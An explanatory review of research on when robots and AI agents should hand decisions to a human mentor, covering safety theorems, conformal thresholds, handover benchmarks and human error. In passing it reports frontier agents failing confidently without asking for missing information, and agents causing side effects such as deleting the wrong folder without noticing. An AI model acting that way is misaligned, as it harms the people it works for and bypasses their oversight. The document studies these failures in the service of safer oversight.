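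The number of answers the robot needs can grow exponentially with the number of ways its situations vary, because each answer covers only nearby situations. If advice is reliable up to a distance of about 0.1, the robot needs roughly ten answers to cover a line of length 1, a hundred to cover a square with sides of that length, and ten billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube. These are upper bounds, and a robot whose situations vary in only a few ways may need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues also expect that starting with recorded data would help significantly. The box-pushing robot has such data in the labels people gave while teaching it, but none of those labels cover situations with drawings.

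### Objects that look alike

Local generalisation seems to fail for objects that look alike but differ in harm, but Plaut and colleagues reply that such objects are not really similar. They discuss two spots on an X-ray, one measuring 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, advice about the first spot would be wrong for the second, but they argue that a better description would then place the two far apart. The agent needs the distances between objects under that description, but not the description itself.

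The network in the earlier example placed wet varnish only 0.22 from dry floor. Suppose crossing the varnish is certain to do irreparable damage and going round it is perfectly safe. The assumption can still hold, but L has to be at least 1/0.22, or about 4.5. A robot with a threshold of 1 crosses without asking. In the 2025 algorithm the threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)), which is 0.1 for two dimensions and 1,000 steps, so the robot asks. It also asks about dry boards whenever a shadow moves them more than 0.1 from the nearest ones it knows. Catching lookalikes therefore requires extra questions, and the distance check catches them only if the description places them further apart than the threshold.

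If two objects have the same description, no threshold can separate them. A child's drawing and a sheet of scrap paper may produce the same sensor readings, but the mentor recognises the drawing and gives different answers. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because it assumes that the mentor's action depends only on what the agent observes. Plaut and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their work, along with the need for perfect distances, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built. Local generalisation is also necessary, since the 2024 paper proves that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without it, even with a learnable mentor.

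### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that needs no measure of similarity. It assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, say 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them.

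Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor decide. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if the result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

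The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example a box smearing ink, and let μ be the true world. A second world-model, μ_E, agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the probability of μ_E relative to μ. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or lets the mentor decide.

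This is the same gap in the evidence that left w₄ undetermined, except that here the agent fills it with the worst possibility. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of μ_E divided by w. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. With β = 0.95 the bound is 5,000, which is no guarantee at all. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision would raise w and relax this requirement.

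The argument works for any unprecedented event E that is simple enough to compute, so the designer never has to specify what counts as harm. It also covers harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent leaves the first crossing of many harmless surfaces to the mentor. The protection ends once E has happened. If the mentor accidentally smears one drawing and the reward doesn't fall, the agent has a precedent for smearing others. The agent's own record of actions and observations must also determine whether E has happened, so harm that depends on state missing from the record isn't covered.

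Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as an idealisation. Computing its beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and that set must include the true world. The results on performance and asking hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach it. Plaut and colleagues avoid the intractable computation and give rates, but they have to assume that distances track harm. Neither theorem is close to a usable guarantee for a household robot, though a programmer could at least build the distance check.

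### Choosing questions on a budget

In practice, a designer usually has a fixed number of questions to allocate. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot asks more questions about the clusters of states where earlier answers contradicted its model. A cluster's information gain is the average disagreement within it. If the gains in three clusters are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the robot asks six of its next ten questions about the first cluster, three about the second and one about the third.

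The robot then chooses a format by weighing how much the format has taught it, how likely the person is to answer in it and how much effort it takes. Suppose approval has a gain of 0.2, a 90% chance of an answer and a cost of 1. Corrections have a gain of 1.2, a 60% chance and a cost of 3. Multiplying the gain by the chance and dividing by the cost gives 0.18 for approval and 0.24 for corrections, so the robot asks for corrections. It also adds a bonus for formats it has rarely used. (The printed formula divides by the information gain, which would favour the least informative format and is undefined at the start, when every gain is 0. The surrounding text describes the opposite.)

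Asking a human a limited number of questions during a learning phase is a sensible way for a robot to learn about states it already knows of. It doesn't cover objects that first appear later, because the robot stops asking once it has used all its questions. If someone lays out drawings a week later, the robot can't ask about them. The designer could reserve some questions for after deployment, but would then need a rule for when to use them.

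### Thresholds from held-back examples

*Conformal prediction* gives a rule for when to act and when to ask. It uses a model's confidence to build a set of possible answers with a known error rate. Ren and others applied it to robots in 2023. Their robot acts if the set contains a single answer and asks a human for help if it contains several.

Suppose the designer holds back 99 labelled cells and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. For an error rate of 10%, the designer takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new cell, the set contains every label with probability at least 0.3. If the model gives "harmful" 0.4 and "harmless" 0.6, both labels are in the set and the robot asks. If the model gives them 0.05 and 0.95, only "harmless" is in the set and the robot acts.

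The guarantee holds because, if the new cell comes from the same source as the 99 held-back ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The score is therefore among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%, and when it is, the set contains the correct label. This argument works for any model, but it fails if the new cell comes from a different source, such as a floor with drawings on it when none of the 99 cells had any. An agent whose model gives wet varnish a 98% probability of being harmless will cross it, and the 90% guarantee does not cover that mistake.

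Even for familiar cells, a guarantee on the overall error rate is weak when harm is rare, because a robot that always predicts "harmless" can meet it without ever asking a human. The designer can require a separate guarantee for harmful cells, but that takes at least 9 harmful examples for an error rate of 10% and at least 99 for a rate of 1%.

The same method can set the threshold for a distance check. The designer measures how far each held-back cell is from its nearest training example and uses the 95th smallest of the 99 distances. The robot will then ask about at most 5% of familiar cells on average. This limits unnecessary questions, but not how often the robot fails to ask about something new.

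*INSIGHT* (2025) compares such triggers with a trained detector, for robots controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. In situations like those used in training, a conformal trigger caught 82% of the moments when the robot needed help, but only 32% of its requests were necessary. A detector trained on detailed labels caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were necessary. A detector trained on sparser labels caught only 19%. The conformal trigger would suit an owner who can tolerate many unnecessary interruptions.

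### Handing over in unfamiliar conditions

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of asking strategies under distribution shift, covering 23 methods in 19 environments. An agent first masters a set of training tasks alone. It is then tested on changed tasks, such as larger mazes, harder video-game levels or blocks in new colours, and at every step it can hand control to an expert or take it back. Handing over control carries a penalty, which ranges from zero to roughly the reward an expert earns per step.

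No method was best in more than three environments. One of the strongest handed over control at random, with a probability tuned beforehand. Methods that relied on the agent's confidence in its next action clearly beat Deep SVDD, a detector of unfamiliar inputs, in 10 of the 19 environments. This is some evidence against the distance check that the theorems recommend, although it comes from only one detector.

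Danesh and colleagues' result may not carry over to side effects, because they measured total reward. An agent that hands control to an expert on a random 30% of steps gets roughly 30% of the expert's help, which can be worthwhile when every step matters a little. But if a single step ruins the drawings, the agent takes that step without help 70% of the time. An agent can also be confident while causing damage, because its confidence is only about how to do the task.

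Danesh and colleagues also trained a strategy directly on the test tasks with the expert present, to estimate how much better the methods could do. Such strategies improved results substantially in 10 environments. They generally worked better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal signals, which suggests that training an agent to work alone doesn't produce internal signals that can readily be used to tell when it needs help.

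The agent has no expert during training, so the researchers tuned each strategy by having a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent play the novice and the fully trained agent play the expert. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. A designer could do the same for side effects by fitting a second penalty without any answers about rugs. The full penalty would be used to answer questions from an agent using the weaker one, and the designer would choose the threshold at which that agent asks about rugs in time.

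Language-model agents are also poor at noticing when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks that lack necessary information, which they can get by asking. Frontier models passed 75–89% of the tasks when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, and most failed confidently without asking anything.

The benchmark's score combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of gaps it asked about, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks ten questions and covers four gaps scores 0.53, while one that asks a hundred questions and covers all five scores 0.10. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on a version of this score improved both its questions and its results, including in other domains. That is encouraging,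 but side effects usually don't block the task the way missing details do, so an agent can delete the wrong folder and finish on time without ever noticing a gap.

### When the person is wrong, tired or late

So far the answers have been free of mistakes. Suppose the person overlooks a harm with probability e and tells the robot to go ahead. The average cost of asking rises to

q + p × [(1 − e)d + e·h]

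With a detour cost of 2 and a query cost of 0.5, the range of p in which asking is the best choice changes as follows:

| Chance that the person overlooks the harm | Ask if the harm is 10 | Ask if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.063 to 0.75 | 0.0005 to 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.063 to 0.72 | 0.0005 to 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.069 to 0.54 | 0.0006 to 0.015 |
| 30% | 0.089 to 0.34 | 0.0007 to 0.005 |

An occasional mistake hardly matters when the harm is mild. When the harm is severe and the person misses one harm in ten, the robot should ask only if p is below 1.5%, and above that it should take the detour without asking. Asking a second person reduces the risk if the two make independent mistakes, but not if both are looking at the same photograph and it doesn't show that the varnish is wet.

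The theorems don't protect against a bad mentor, since they measure regret against what the mentor would have done. A mentor with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and an agent that matches this mentor has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues say that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application. Their mentor also follows a fixed policy, but a person may answer the same question differently when tired.

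How the robot asks also affects the errors. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. So "What would you do here?" is a safer question than "May I do this?", because the person can answer from habit without foreseeing what the robot's plan would cause.

Liampas admits that people would struggle to judge a reward function from its list of weights, which his simulated human did easily. He suggests showing people the routes that each function produces and highlighting where they differ. His robot also needs a separate answer for every environment in a batch, so his basic set-up of four batches, with five environments and five questions per batch, requires 100 answers. When he used one answer for a whole batch, the robot never settled on a reward function.

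Fatigue can cancel most of the benefit of extra questions. Suppose a day contains five harmful situations. A selective robot asks ten questions that cover four of them, and the person answering misses 2% of the harms they are asked about. A cautious robot asks 200 questions that cover all five, but the person, now tired, misses 20%. The selective robot avoids 3.9 harms on average, while the cautious one asks twenty times as many questions to avoid 4.0. These miss rates are invented, and the right number of questions depends on the real ones. The experiments of Liampas and of Danesh and colleagues didn't measure these rates, because programs, which don't get tired, gave all the answers. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated experts may not capture human variability and bias, and that a fixed penalty per question is unrealistic.

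The loss from asking a question can include the delay. If taking the person's attention counts as a loss of 0.5 and each minute of waiting adds 0.1, the total reaches 1.6 after 11 minutes, and at that point asking about the drawings is never worthwhile. The person may also not answer. Suppose an answer comes with probability a, and otherwise the robot waits in vain and then takes the detour. Asking can then beat an immediate detour only if a is above q/d, which is 25% here. If half the questions go unanswered, the range in which the robot should ask shrinks to between 0.17 and 0.5.

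*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews older research on transferring control between people and machines, which already weighed the quality of a decision against delays. It recommends that modern agents also consider whether they can undo an action and whether a person is available. For example, a robot waiting to hear about the drawings could vacuum another room. A car approaching an unfamiliar puddle at speed can't wait for an answer, so it has to slow down unless it asked about puddles before the trip.
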